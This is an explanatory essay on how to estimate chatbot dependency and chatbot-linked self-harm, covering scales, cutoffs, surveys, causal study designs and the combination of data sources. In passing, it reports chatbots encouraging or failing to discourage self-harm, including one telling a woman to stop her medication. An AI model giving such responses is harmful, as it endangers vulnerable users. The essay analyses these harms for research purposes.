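Compulsive use may also be a symptom of another problem. In a study of Chinese adolescents that Vasiliu cites, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A doctor who diagnosed chatbot addiction might treat the chatbot use and overlook the depression.

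The case for recognising chatbot addiction as a disorder rests on people who seem unable to control their use and suffer for it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on discussions in 14 Reddit communities, and UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that chatbot use was affecting some users' daily lives. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users described grief, anger and distress. Unlike games, chatbots answer at once, adapt to the individual and seem to care. A diagnosis could help people get treatment and would give researchers a common definition. The World Health Organization recognised gaming disorder despite critics' warnings that the diagnosis would turn a hobby into an illness.

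Sceptics of a chatbot addiction diagnosis have the stronger case for now. Even Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary that compares AI companies with drug cartels, argues that it is far too early to add one to the diagnostic manuals. But a lack of good evidence doesn't show that few people are affected. A survey can count people who have repeatedly failed to cut down their chatbot use and whose sleep, work or relationships have suffered, however psychiatrists later classify them.

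### From answers to a percentage

Most studies measure dependency with a scale, which is a set of questions (items) whose answers add up to a score. Researchers write items for each symptom and check whether the answers correlate as their theory predicts. To estimate prevalence, they also need a cutoff, the score at which someone counts as dependent.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, based a nine-item scale on the DSM's criteria for internet gaming disorder. Each item asks about the past year. In paraphrase, they are:

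| Symptom | Experience in the past year |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Often found it hard not to use generative AI while doing something else |
| Tolerance | Regularly felt dissatisfied because they wanted more time with it |
| Withdrawal | Often felt insecure without access to it |
| Persistence | Tried to cut down and failed |
| Escape | Regularly used it to take their mind off problems |
| Problems | Often got distracted from work or study by thoughts of using it |
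| Deception | Regularly hid their use from others |
| Displacement | Regularly neglected hobbies or other activities for it |
| Conflict | Had serious problems at work or school because of time spent on it |

Some of these items could pick up reasonable behaviour. A student may hide AI use from a teacher who bans it, and a translator may feel insecure without a tool the job now depends on.

Sun and colleagues developed the scale with 1,508 adults and validated it with another 1,426, all from online panels in China and the United States. They used a statistical method to sort participants into four groups by the similarity of their answers. The highest-scoring group made up 5% to 10% of participants, which Sun and colleagues call a prevalence rate. But they neither chose a cutoff nor tested one against clinical interviews, and this kind of method can produce a highest-scoring group even in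 a sample where nobody is ill.

The published counts for the second sample also raise doubts. They imply that about 15% of American participants were in the high-risk group, compared with 4% of Chinese participants. Yet more than half of the Americans were in the lowest-risk group, while 80% of the Chinese were in the two middle groups. Part of this difference could come from Chinese participants avoiding extreme answers. Sun and colleagues had to adjust their model for four items that did not work the same way in both countries.

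Bogus respondents who agree with everything would also end up in the high-risk group. The mean age in that group is 38, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 36 years. That spread is impossible if everyone was between 18 and 100, so either the table contains an error or at least one participant's recorded age was implausible.

A cutoff can change the result enormously. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users say whether they have each of six symptoms: preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, escape and deception. A separate question asks whether their chatbot use has damaged their daily life. The answers are invented:

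| Number of symptoms | Users | Users with impaired daily life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 6 |
| 3 | 50 | 8 |
| 4 | 26 | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |

If dependence requires at least three symptoms, 100 people qualify, a prevalence of 10%. Requiring at least five lowers the prevalence to 2.4%, and also requiring impaired daily life lowers it to 1.2%. Of the 100 people who qualify under the loosest rule, 71 do not have impaired daily lives. The strictest rule excludes 27 of the 39 people who do.

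Real answers can be just as sensitive to the cutoff. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) gave a ten-item scale to 114 American adults. Seven of them (6.1%) had an average score above the neutral midpoint, but nobody averaged "somewhat agree" or higher. Both cutoffs are plausible, so the prevalence could be reported as 6.1% or zero.

Clinicians can test a cutoff by interviewing respondents without knowing their scores. *Revision and validation of the screen addiction scale* recommends this kind of study for a related scale that has no clinical cutoff yet. Suppose clinicians interview 500 people and judge 50 of them dependent. A cutoff of three symptoms might correctly identify 45 of the 50 but wrongly include 36 of the other 450, while a cutoff of five might identify only 30 but wrongly include four. If 1% of a population were dependent, the three-symptom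 cutoff would give a prevalence of 8.8% and the five-symptom cutoff 1.5%. Researchers could use the error rates from the interviews to correct both figures to 1%.

The clinicians would also need a definition of chatbot dependency, and no diagnostic manual has one. Researchers would have to write one and have two clinicians assess the same people separately. If the clinicians often disagreed, their judgements would be a poor standard for testing any scale.

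### What happened with gaming disorder

Estimates for video games have varied for the same reasons. In 2013 the DSM-5 proposed nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and suggested that meeting five within a year should qualify for a diagnosis. Research groups turned these and other criteria into many different questionnaires.

Sun and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Stevens and colleagues (2020) estimated a worldwide prevalence of 3.05%, and Liao and colleagues (2022) found 12% in East Asia. Sun and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the difference, but measurement could explain much of it. In Stevens and colleagues' analysis, the choice of questionnaire accounted for about three quarters of the variation between estimates. Including only studies with stricter sampling reduced the worldwide figure to about 2%, with a confidence interval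 from 0.2% to 17%.

Sun and colleagues argue that their figure of 5% to 10% is comparable with findings on gaming. This is weak support, because almost any figure would be comparable with some study of gaming.

The ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder is narrower than a simple count of symptoms. It requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and keeps playing despite negative consequences, and that this pattern causes significant impairment. A definition of chatbot dependency could include the same requirements, so that enthusiastic users aren't counted as dependent.

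Early figures for AI resemble the higher ones for gaming. Vasiliu cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. In another, 33% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe showed addictive patterns, although 66% reported failed attempts to cut down. Counting everyone with that one symptom as addicted would have doubled the prevalence. Most of this research covers narrow groups. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, of which more than half used college or university students and 17 took place in China.

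### What population surveys have found

No national survey appears to have used a clinically validated dependency scale on a random sample. One of the largest studies, *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested a scale on 19,484 Chinese students in grades 4 to 9. That is enough to study subgroups in detail, but the sample came from schools and included only students who had used generative AI. High scores in such a sample are not evidence about adults, and the sample's size does not make the scale's cutoff more valid.

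Polling organisations and government bodies have measured related experiences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey on emotional and social uses of AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of American teenagers. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs an annual survey of "smartphone overdependence", and DigitalToday reports the results for 2025.

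| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2,028 people in the UK | Use of AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |
| Pew | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew | Same teenagers | Ever used chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
| Pew | Same teenagers | How often they use chatbots | 4% "almost constantly", 12% several times a day |
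| South Korea | National survey (10,000 households in 2023) | Overdependence on smartphones | 22.7% at risk overall, 43.0% at ages 10 to 19 |

The British question covered companionship, emotional support and social interaction, so it would count both someone who once asked ChatGPT how to cheer up a friend and someone in love with a chatbot. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* adds that 5% used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. But the institute's breakdown by product leaves out people who never used AI in these ways, so the 5% is probably a share of the remaining third, or less than 2% of the whole sample.

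The UK AI Security Institute also looked for signs of withdrawal. In a Reddit community for Character.AI, negative posts surged when the service went down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal or changes in their behaviour. This is evidence that some users experience withdrawal, but it can't show how common it is, because people who post during an outage are likely to be among the keenest users, and many may just be annoyed.

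The Pew survey ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that Pew weighted the answers to represent teenagers who live with their parents. The 4% who use chatbots almost constantly were about 58 respondents, and a confidence interval would run from roughly 3% to 5%. These teenagers may be dependent, or they may keep a chatbot open for homework. Pew Research Center found that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, far more than had sought emotional support. In the same survey, 21% said they use TikTok almost constantly, so defining dependency as constant use would count about five times as many teenagers as dependent on TikTok as on chatbots.

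OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment is far lower than most of the others because it covers a much narrower condition in a single week.

South Korea has the most experience of measuring digital dependency across a population. It has run its survey since 2004, so researchers can follow changes over time. The Asia Business Daily's *Tired Parents Say "It's Okay to Watch Short-Form Videos" to Rest* reports that the 2023 round sampled 10,000 households. But the survey measures overdependence on smartphones, so it cannot distinguish a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night from one who watches videos. The "at risk" label is also broad if it covers 43% of teenagers.

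The ministry named generative AI as one possible reason why the teenage figure rose by 0.4 percentage points in 2025. The national trend gives little support for this. The share of all Koreans at risk fell from 24.2% in 2021 to 22.7% in 2025, even though the share who had ever used generative AI rose from 12.3% in 2023 to 38.9% in 2025, according to a separate official survey reported by Son. AI could still have replaced other compulsive uses of the phone, or harmed a small group while the average improved. A survey would have to ask about chatbots directly to find out.

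### Interviewing the same people again

A one-off survey cannot show whether dependence lasts. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 users are dependent one January and 50 are dependent the next. If 45 of them are the same people, most cases last at least a year and few new ones appear. If only five are the same, most people recover and 45 others become dependent. In either case, surveying a new sample each January would give 5% both years.

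Repeated interviews can reveal the difference, but an unreliable scale will show changes that didn't happen. If it wrongly flags 2% of the 950 unaffected users, and different ones each year, about 19 of the new cases will be false. Researchers can estimate this error by repeating the questionnaire after two weeks, when few people's dependency will have changed.

Following people over time also helps show what came before the problem. In 2024, Suh and colleagues' participants took part in a five-week experiment and answered questions about why they used AI. A year later, those who had wanted company or an escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use than those without these motives. Practical motives and a desire for entertainment also predicted higher scores.

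Problematic use was more strongly correlated with using AI for emotional purposes (0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with how often people used it (0.44). This supports keeping heavy use and dependency separate, but the comparison inflates the correlation with emotional use. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use in the same questionnaire as problematic use, and their problematic-use scale derives from one that already covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

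The study measured problematic use only at the end, so it could not count new cases or recoveries. Of the 149 people who completed the experiment, 35 did not take part in the follow-up. They may have been at higher risk, since 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. If 15% of the missing 35 had scored above the midpoint, the overall share would have been about 8% instead of 6%.

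## How can a chatbot's contribution be separated from coincidence?

Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. In February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicides for 2025. If the people who died were as likely as other adults to use chatbots daily, about 11,700 of them would have been daily users by coincidence.

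Adjusting for age lowers this figure slightly, because people over 65 account for more than a fifth of suicides but rarely use chatbots every day. The table applies Pew's rates to the 2024 suicide counts in the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026). The age split is approximate because the two sources use different age bands.

| Age | Suicides | Daily chatbot users | Expected by coincidence |
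|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 8,900 | 31% | 2,800 |
| 30–49 | 16,300 | 34% | 5,500 |
| 50–64 | 11,600 | 19% | 2,200 |
| 65 and over | 10,500 | 7% | 700 |
| All adults | 47,300 | | about 11,000 |

This still assumes that, within each age group, people who die by suicide use chatbots as much as everyone else. Men account for 80% of suicides, so a difference between men's and women's use would also change the result. Even so, the rough figure implies that about 30 daily users would die by suicide on an average day, and most of them would have opened a chatbot within a day or so of their death. Someone's use of ChatGPT the night before they died is therefore very weak evidence that it contributed.

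Coincidence matters even more for non-fatal harm. About 2.2 million American adults reported a suicide attempt in 2024, so roughly half a million of them would be daily chatbot users today. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports that 14.3 million adults, about one in 19, seriously considered suicide that year. Any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

Counting only people who had recently discussed suicide with a chatbot would not remove the problem, because people close to attempting suicide are much more likely than others to talk about it.

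### Distress can lead to chatbot use

Epidemiologists call it reverse causation when an apparent effect is really the cause. Folk and Dunn (2026) looked for it in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by surveying more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. More use also predicted more isolation later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, loneliness predicted chatbot use, but not the reverse. They call the analyses exploratory and urge caution.

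Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both chatbot use and the harm. The end of a marriage, for example, may lead a man to have suicidal thoughts and also to spend his evenings talking to a chatbot. Existing illness is another obvious confounder. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* found that users of a mental health chatbot screened positive for suicide risk more often than patients in ordinary outpatient care, and most of those who screened positive were already receiving psychiatric care.

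Researchers can adjust only for confounders they have measured. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Reddit users who adopted the companion app Replika with similar people who did not. Over time, the Replika users' posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. HIIT calls this one of the first causal examinations of the question. The same project also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or a breakup. If a Reddit user never mentioned a breakup in their posts, the researchers could not adjust for it.

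### What victims and relatives can know

A woman may know that a chatbot told her to stop taking her medication and that she stopped the same day. This is good evidence, and often nobody else has it. But she can't know whether she would have stopped anyway.

Relatives know less. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a mother who learned of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT only months after the daughter's death, when a friend looked through the daughter's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of them. If an interviewer had asked the mother earlier, she would have reported no chatbot involvement. Families can also overstate a chatbot's role, because a disturbing transcript offers an explanation for a death that otherwise makes no sense.

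Drug-safety reviewers judge individual reports partly by whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, eased when they stopped and came back when they took it again. If a man's delusion faded when he deleted a chatbot app and returned when he reinstalled it, that would be fairly convincing evidence that the chatbot contributed, but no such test is possible after a suicide.

Writers often ignore the distinction between contribution and coincidence. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter says chatbot use "caused harm" to the 38 patients in the Danish psychiatric records, but the researchers who studied the records do not claim this.

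### Case-control and cohort studies

In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have suffered a harm with similar people who have not, and count how many in each group had used a chatbot beforehand. Suppose that 30 of 200 people treated for self-harm had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 40 of 400 people from the general public. The odds ratio is (30/170) / (40/360), or about 1.6, which looks like a substantial risk. If the researchers instead chose 400 controls from people treated for depression who had not injured themselves, and 56 of them had used a chatbot this way, the odds ratio would fall to about 1.1. The design's main weaknesses are the choice of controls and the tendency of people who have been harmed to search their memories harder for a cause.

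A cohort study follows users and non-users who were similar at the start and compares how many later come to harm. It shows whether the chatbot use or the harm came first, but people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users at the start and 439 about a year later. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If the people who got worse were the most likely to drop out, both studies would understate the harm.

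Cohorts also have to be very large to study rare events. Suppose 10% of adults use a chatbot in a way that raises their risk of a suicide attempt by 20%, and 0.8% of other adults attempt suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a cohort study would have to follow about 300,000 people for a year, while a case-control study would need roughly 5,000 people who had attempted suicide and 5,000 who had not. As of August 2026, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, no study had followed young people over time to find out how chatbots affect their suicide risk.

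### Comparing people with themselves

In a case-crossover study, each person serves as their own control. Researchers might take 100 people who attempted suicide and compare their chat logs from the day before the attempt with their logs from the same weekday four weeks earlier. People who had a long conversation on both days, or on neither, don't affect the odds ratio. If 40 had one only on the day before the attempt and 16 only on the earlier day, the odds ratio is 40/16, or 2.5.

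This removes confounding by anything that stays the same over those weeks, such as sex, upbringing or a long-standing illness, but not by things that change. A breakup the day before or a worsening mood could explain both the long conversation and the attempt. Growth in chatbot use would also push the ratio up, since people would tend to use chatbots more on the later day whatever happened to them. The design suits sudden events but is of little use for studying dependency.

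### When a company changes its product

A product change can act as a natural experiment because it alters many people's chatbot use at once, for reasons unrelated to their individual mental health. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 such changes, including shutdowns and new restrictions. It compared posts in each product's Reddit community with the trend before the change, and adjusted for shifts in three other communities. The odds that a post contained suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, with an interval from −1% to 25%. The increase was larger when the change removed something users relied on to sustain their relationship with the chatbot.

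These are shares of posts, and upset users probably post more after a change, so the share could rise without anyone becoming more suicidal. The selection of events also favours a positive result. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was documented evidence that users had reacted badly. The study also measures the effect of losing a companion rather than the effect of having one, and people might grieve for a companion that had been good for them.

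Health records would give a better outcome measure. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports on a study that found that suicide mortality fell most in the states where hotline use had grown most, although the hotline may not be the only reason. A similar study could use Character.AI's late-2025 ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, comparing hospital visits for self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the ban. The effect would be hard to detect, though. If 5% of the younger group had used the product and it had raised those users' risk by a fifth, the ban would cut the whole group's visits by only about 1%.

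### Randomised trials

Random assignment deals with both reverse causation and confounding, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

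On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, the voice groups ended 0.07 and 0.11 points below the text group. These differences are tiny, and they appear after an adjustment for time spent, which partly undoes the randomisation because the voices led people to talk for longer. Another version of the abstract by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but they had chosen how long to use it, so that finding is as open to reverse causation as a survey result.

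*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that varied how warmly a chatbot behaved. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the same model every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale but had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05).

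Kirk and colleagues also calculate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the AI more while liking it less. They call this a signal of dependency formation, but it is far from a disorder, and the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.025, one-sided test).

Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so neither can show the effect of using one compared with not using one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

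Researchers can learn almost nothing about suicide from trials of this size. At the national rate, about one person in a group of 2,000 adults would attempt suicide in four weeks, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to be harmful. A company could learn more by releasing a safety update to a random half of its users first. With millions of users, it could compare how often rare signs of distress appear with and without the update, but it would only detect signs that appear in conversations.

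### From relative risk to a share of cases

The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. If p is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk (their risk divided by that of unexposed people), then:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If 10% of people are exposed and their risk is 1.2 times as high, the attributable fraction is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. For American suicides, that would be roughly 960 deaths a year. About 5,700 of the people who died would have been exposed, and for five out of six of them the exposure would have been a coincidence. Examining individual cases could hardly show which deaths were due to the exposure.

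The effect would also be hard to see in aggregate. Among people who died, 11.8% would have been exposed instead of 10%, and that 1.8-point difference is smaller than the margin of error of an investigation of 600 randomly chosen deaths, which is about 2.6 points. National totals would not reveal the effect either, since the suicide rate fell by 2% just between 2023 and 2024.

The formula assumes that the relative risk is causal, and it will produce a plausible number even when it isn't. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used AI daily. Their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher. Treating 1.3 as the relative risk gives an attributable fraction of 3%. But this was a one-off survey, so if depressed people simply use AI more, the true fraction is zero. (An odds ratio also exaggerates the relative risk when the condition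 is common, as depression is.)

### Harms that chatbots prevent

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody counts the lives chatbots save. It cites a study of over 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said, without being asked, that the app had saved them from suicide. Futurism reports that the researchers who examined the Danish records also found 32 people whose use of chatbots for therapy or companionship appeared constructive, alongside the 38 apparent cases of harm.

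The objection is correct about policy, since a restriction that prevented 100 suicides and caused 150 would be a mistake. It also shows a limit of the designs above, which estimate only a net effect. If chatbots caused 300 suicide attempts and prevented 300, the relative risk would be 1 and the attributable fraction zero, although 300 people had been harmed.

But the 30 Replika users, like a grieving parent, can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Self-reports also favour the chatbot when the outcome is death, because a survey can include people it saved but not people whose deaths it contributed to.

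A survey could ask about harm and help in the same way. Interviewers would ask people who had talked to a chatbot while suicidal whether the last such conversation made the thoughts stronger, weaker or no different, and randomly vary which option they read first. They would then ask what the chatbot wrote, and whether the person contacted someone afterward or put off doing so. They could ask the same questions about friends and helplines for comparison. Researchers should publish the number of people whose thoughts got stronger separately from the number whose thoughts got weaker, since subtracting one from the other would hide how many people reported harm.

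### Causal claims from a prevalence survey

A survey can set an upper limit on the share of some harms that chatbots caused. If only 2% of people who survived a suicide attempt had discussed suicide with a chatbot beforehand, such conversations can't have caused more than 2% of those attempts, assuming people answered accurately. A survey can also count the people who blame a chatbot for harm or credit it with helping, and repeated interviews can show whether the chatbot use or the distress came first.

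The survey cannot show how many of the people in that 2% would have been safe without the chatbot. A higher rate of harm among users than among non-users wouldn't show this either, even in a perfect random sample. Researchers would need to combine the survey's estimate of exposure with a relative risk from a trial or a good natural experiment. No such relative risk exists yet for suicide attempts.

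## Can the sources be combined into one estimate?

Surveys, incident databases and company records each miss different cases, so combining them could give a more accurate estimate than any of them alone. Researchers have to use one source to fill a gap in another, or to measure the other's errors, because the sources count different things and averaging their figures wouldn't work.

The fullest attempt so far is a framework by Mengesha and colleagues for assessing whether an AI harm is growing and whether it is growing faster than people's exposure to it. An analyst starts by writing a four-part question, known as SORT.

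| Part | Meaning | In the self-harm question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

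The subject and the opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines what counts as a case. The same worry can lead to several valid questions. Another analyst could ask only about teenagers, or about deaths, and would need different data.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and the final result is only as reliable as the weakest of these estimates. Each estimate uses the best available of four tiers of evidence. In tier 1, an authoritative source gives the number directly. In tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources. In tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains, which is tier 4.

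The method works best for self-driving cars. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 (tier 1). Mengesha and colleagues estimate from industry figures that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025 (tier 2). Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They made no estimate for wrongful arrests due to facial recognition, because campaigners had documented only a handful of cases a year and nobody knows how many searches state and local police run.

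Giving no estimate is often better than basing one on a poor proxy. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates exposure to deepfakes from the number of "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, have given to deepfake software. Stars show how popular the software is with programmers, which is weak evidence of how many people encounter deepfakes.

Together, the two trends place a harm in one of four categories. A harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both are falling.

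### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues found no tier 1 source for chatbots and self-harm, so they built a tier 2 estimate, mostly from company data. The table follows their steps for the first and last months. They did not publish every intermediate number, so some numbers in the table are reconstructions.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
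| ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots | 75% | 63% |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots, if 18% of users are American | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week, at 0.15% of users | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Relevant conversations per month | 220,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 8% |
| Bad responses per month | 130,000 | 130,000 |

Adding up the months gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues use OpenAI's test results for its successive default models to set the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October. That makes 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

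Exposure therefore tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7. Harm per exposure fell from 60% to 33% of relevant conversations, so the classification is "mitigating", even though total harm rose.

They express their uncertainty as ranges, judging that the true harm in each year probably lies between half and twice their estimate, and the true exposure between two-thirds and one and a half times theirs. They then draw random values from these ranges many times and classify each result. When the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, an adjustment moves weight to "unclassifiable". The result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Without the adjustment, the same inputs give roughly 82%, 4% and 14%.

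### Does the estimate hold up?

Mengesha and colleagues in effect base their estimate on OpenAI's data alone, scaled up to cover other companies. They cite several surveys as context but use no survey answers in the calculation. The incident databases supply only a minimum, which is far too low to affect an estimate in the millions.

The fall in harm per exposure also follows directly from one input, the share of bad responses. Harm was calculated by multiplying exposure by that share, so dividing harm by exposure gives the share back. The number of users and the 0.15% affect the result only by determining how much each month counts. The random draws treat errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, even though harm was calculated from exposure. If the number of users in 2025 were 30% too high, harm and exposure would both be 30% too high and their ratio would not change.

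So the classification depends mainly on OpenAI's tests, which are deliberately difficult. The company warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. The true share of bad responses could be far below 60% in 2024 and 8% in late 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out, which is a partial answer. If bad responses were always ten times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and harm per exposure would still fall by almost half. The argument fails if the bias changes. For example, if OpenAI chose test conversations on which an older model had failed, that model would look worse than it was in ordinary use, and the tests would exaggerate the improvement.

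OpenAI's own results differ on the size of the improvement. The estimate's shares imply that bad responses became 87% less common between GPT-4o, the older default model, and the October 2025 version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found a reduction of only 52%. But the estimate's drop in the share of bad responses from 20% in August to 8% in October, a 60% reduction, is close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI reports for its live service.

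Another weak point is applying one company's rates to every chatbot, especially since ChatGPT's share of the market was shrinking. Google's Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, had published no comparable data by May 2026. Character.AI is much smaller, with about 45 million monthly users in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known deaths involve teenagers.

The next table shows what happens to the estimate when one assumption changes. The alternatives are invented, except for the 52%.

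| Assumption | Bad responses in 2024 | Bad responses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 million (60%) | 4 million (33%) |
| Tests exaggerate bad responses tenfold | 0.24 million (6%) | 0.4 million (3%) |
| Other companies' chatbots did not improve | 2.4 million (60%) | 5.1 million (43%) |
| Bad responses fell by 52% from August 2025 | 2.4 million (60%) | 5.1 million (43%) |
| 0.30% of users discussed suicide each week in 2024 | 4.8 million (60%) | 4 million (33%) |

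Harm per exposure falls in every row, so the fall is fairly robust, at least for ChatGPT. The rise in the total is less certain because it disappears in the last row, and nobody has published a figure for 2024 that would rule that row out.

Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. If the number of users grew steadily that year, bad responses peaked at about 650,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, no more than in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. On their own assumptions, the rising annual total alone would mislead readers about the number of bad responses by December.

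Even a perfect count of bad responses would not measure how many people were injured. OpenAI counts a response as good only if it fully complies with the company's guidelines, so a kind reply that failed to mention a helpline might count as bad. The estimate of 4 million conversations is nearly twice the number of American adults who reported a suicide attempt in 2024. Most of these conversations probably did not lead to an attempt, and the estimate does not show how many did.

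Two conclusions still hold. Americans had many more conversations with chatbots about suicide in 2025 than in 2024, unless the share of users who have them fell sharply. ChatGPT's responses also improved in the second half of 2025. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are best read as illustrations of the method.

### Counting what two lists share

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases appear on none of the lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark and release one catch, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

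Suppose a hospital lists 40 people with chatbot-linked injuries and a support group lists 60, with 12 people on both. The hospital has found 12 of the support group's 60 cases, or 20%. If it has found 20% of all cases, its 40 people imply a total of 200:

total = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different people, so 112 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula for small samples, which here gives a total of 191, with a confidence interval from roughly 120 to 265.

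The same study sets out four assumptions. The lists must cover the same clearly defined population, researchers must be able to match the cases reliably, neither list may depend on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. In this example, poor matching alone could raise the estimate from 200 to 300, if the support group's reports were anonymous and researchers recognised only eight of the 12 shared cases.

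Two databases built from news stories violate the independence assumption. Suppose 1,000 people are injured and newspapers report on 50 of them. Each database picks up 80% of the reported cases, so each contains 40, and 32 are in both. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which is the number of reported injuries and leaves out the other 950. In general, when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

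Capture–recapture could give an absurdly low estimate for self-harm. If the OECD monitor's three individual cases for 2025 were all among the AI Incident Database's six, the method would estimate only six cases in the whole United States.

Lists can also overlap too little. A list of people treated in hospital and a list of people who died before reaching one would share almost no names, and the formula would give a total that is far too high. Researchers can't detect either kind of dependence from two lists, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three.

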